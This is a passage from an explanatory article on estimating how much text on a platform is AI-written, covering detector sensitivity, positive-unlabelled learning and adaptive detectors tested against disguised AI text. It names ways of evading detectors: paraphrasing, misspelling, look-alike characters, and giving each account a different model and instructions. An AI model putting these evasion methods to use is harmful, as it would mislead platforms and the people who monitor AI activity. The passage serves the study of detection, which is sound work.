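Sometimes a limit on sensitivity is enough to show whether prevalence rose or fell. At the end of this example, prevalence is at least 10.5%, because sensitivity can't exceed 1. If sensitivity was above 0.525 at the start, prevalence was below 10.5% then and must have risen. Testing the detector on a new sample of known agents would also help. If it flagged 18 of 20 at the end of the period, it would be very unlikely that sensitivity had stayed at 0.55.

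Epidemiologists can model an antibody test's changing sensitivity because antibody levels, unlike detectors, change fairly regularly, and the pattern can be learned from labelled data. In *Prevalence Estimation and Optimal Classification Methods to Account for Time Dependence*, Bedekar, Kearsley and Patrone (2022) modelled how antibody levels rise and fall after infection, using data from patients whose dates of first symptoms were known. Their method estimates how many people were infected in the first period, predicts those people's later antibody levels, and attributes whatever earlier infections don't explain in each later period to new infections. In simulations with enough samples, the average estimate matched the true prevalence, although random errors built up over time.

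### Learning from unlabelled text

Unlike the methods so far, which use only the detector's verdicts, positive-unlabelled learning uses the current texts themselves. It needs examples of one known class, called the positive class, and an unlabelled collection that mixes both classes. When the known class is human text, the aim is to estimate how much of the collection differs from it.

Ren and colleagues used an algorithm from Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*. With human text as the known class, it works as follows:

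1. Train a classifier to separate known human texts from the unlabelled ones, provisionally treating all unlabelled texts as AI.
2. Score other texts from both groups, and look for a range of scores that contains many human texts and almost no AI texts.
3. Divide the share of unlabelled texts in that range by the share of known human texts in it. The result estimates how much of the unlabelled collection is human.
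4. Set aside that proportion of the unlabelled texts, choosing those that look most human, and retrain the classifier with the rest as examples of AI text.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose 40% of known human texts score above 0.9, compared with 32% of unlabelled texts. If no AI text scores that high, humans wrote 0.32 / 0.40 = 80% of the unlabelled collection and AI wrote 20%. If 5% of those AI texts also scored above 0.9, 33% of the collection would, and the estimated AI share would fall to 17.5% even though the true share was still 20%. AI texts in the chosen range can only raise the estimated human share, so the algorithm looks for the range where this ratio is lowest, excluding ranges with too few texts for a reliable estimate.

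The method needs such a range because the data do not determine the AI share without further assumptions. The same data could come from a collection that is 80% human text and 20% AI text, or from one that is 70% human text and 30% AI text, if a third of that AI text looks exactly like human writing. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes the usual assumption, called irreducibility, that the unknown class (here, AI text) is not a mixture that includes the known class (human text). The algorithm makes a stronger assumption, that only human texts reach a certain range of scores.

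If AI text overlaps with human writing, the method underestimates the AI share, so its estimate is a lower limit with the same weakness as the one from flags. If human writing has changed since the known examples were collected, some current human text will look like AI text and the estimate may be too high.

### How well adaptation works

Ren and colleagues call their approach test-time adaptation because the detector learns from the texts it has to classify. In their experiment, the adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the disguised AI text, compared with 27.0% for Pangram. The figures are not fully comparable. Pangram classified whole abstracts without access to examples of the disguise, while the adaptive detector classified sentences after learning from unlabelled text that contained such examples.

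In the last round of Ren and colleagues' repeated game, the adaptive detector caught 99% of disguised sentences, while the ordinary retrained detector caught about half. The adaptive detector's balanced accuracy of 94.4% implies that it also flagged about 10% of human sentences. However, the evader had designed those disguised sentences to fool the previous version of the adaptive detector. If the detector received no new unlabelled text, an evader could defeat it too. The unlabelled training text in the game was 75% AI-written, a much larger share than on most platforms, although they report that relatively small amounts of AI text were enough.

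The method needs one class that is known and stable. To study changes in human writing, Ren and colleagues made AI text the known class, using AI rewrites of abstracts from the year under study. This version correctly classified 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020, whereas the ordinary detector became much worse. It also produced the much lower estimate of the rise in AI use from 2020 to 2025. But this version can misclassify text from an unfamiliar AI model as human, which may partly explain the lower estimate. The researchers did not test the method on human and AI writing that change at the same time, as they probably do on real platforms.

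AI texts must also be separable from human texts. In theory, they need not resemble each other, but in practice the classifier needs enough examples of each style to learn to recognise it.

The best evidence on diverse AI text comes from Ren and colleagues' tests on RAID, a public collection of human and AI texts. They pooled AI texts altered in 11 ways, such as by misspelling words, paraphrasing or swapping letters for look-alike characters. On this mixture, the adaptive detector correctly identified 93% of AI texts and 82% of human texts, while an ordinary detector identified 95% and 75%. Adaptation brought only a small overall gain here, although it had raised detection from 60% to 100% when look-alike letters were the only alteration.

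The training data contained roughly 300 examples of each alteration, so the mixture was still much less diverse than the agents on a large platform might be. Suppose half of the AI texts in the earlier example come in styles too rare for the classifier to learn, and these texts score like human texts. Then 36% of the collection scores above 0.9, and the estimated AI share is 10% instead of 20%. An operator could cause this deliberately by giving every account a different model and different instructions.
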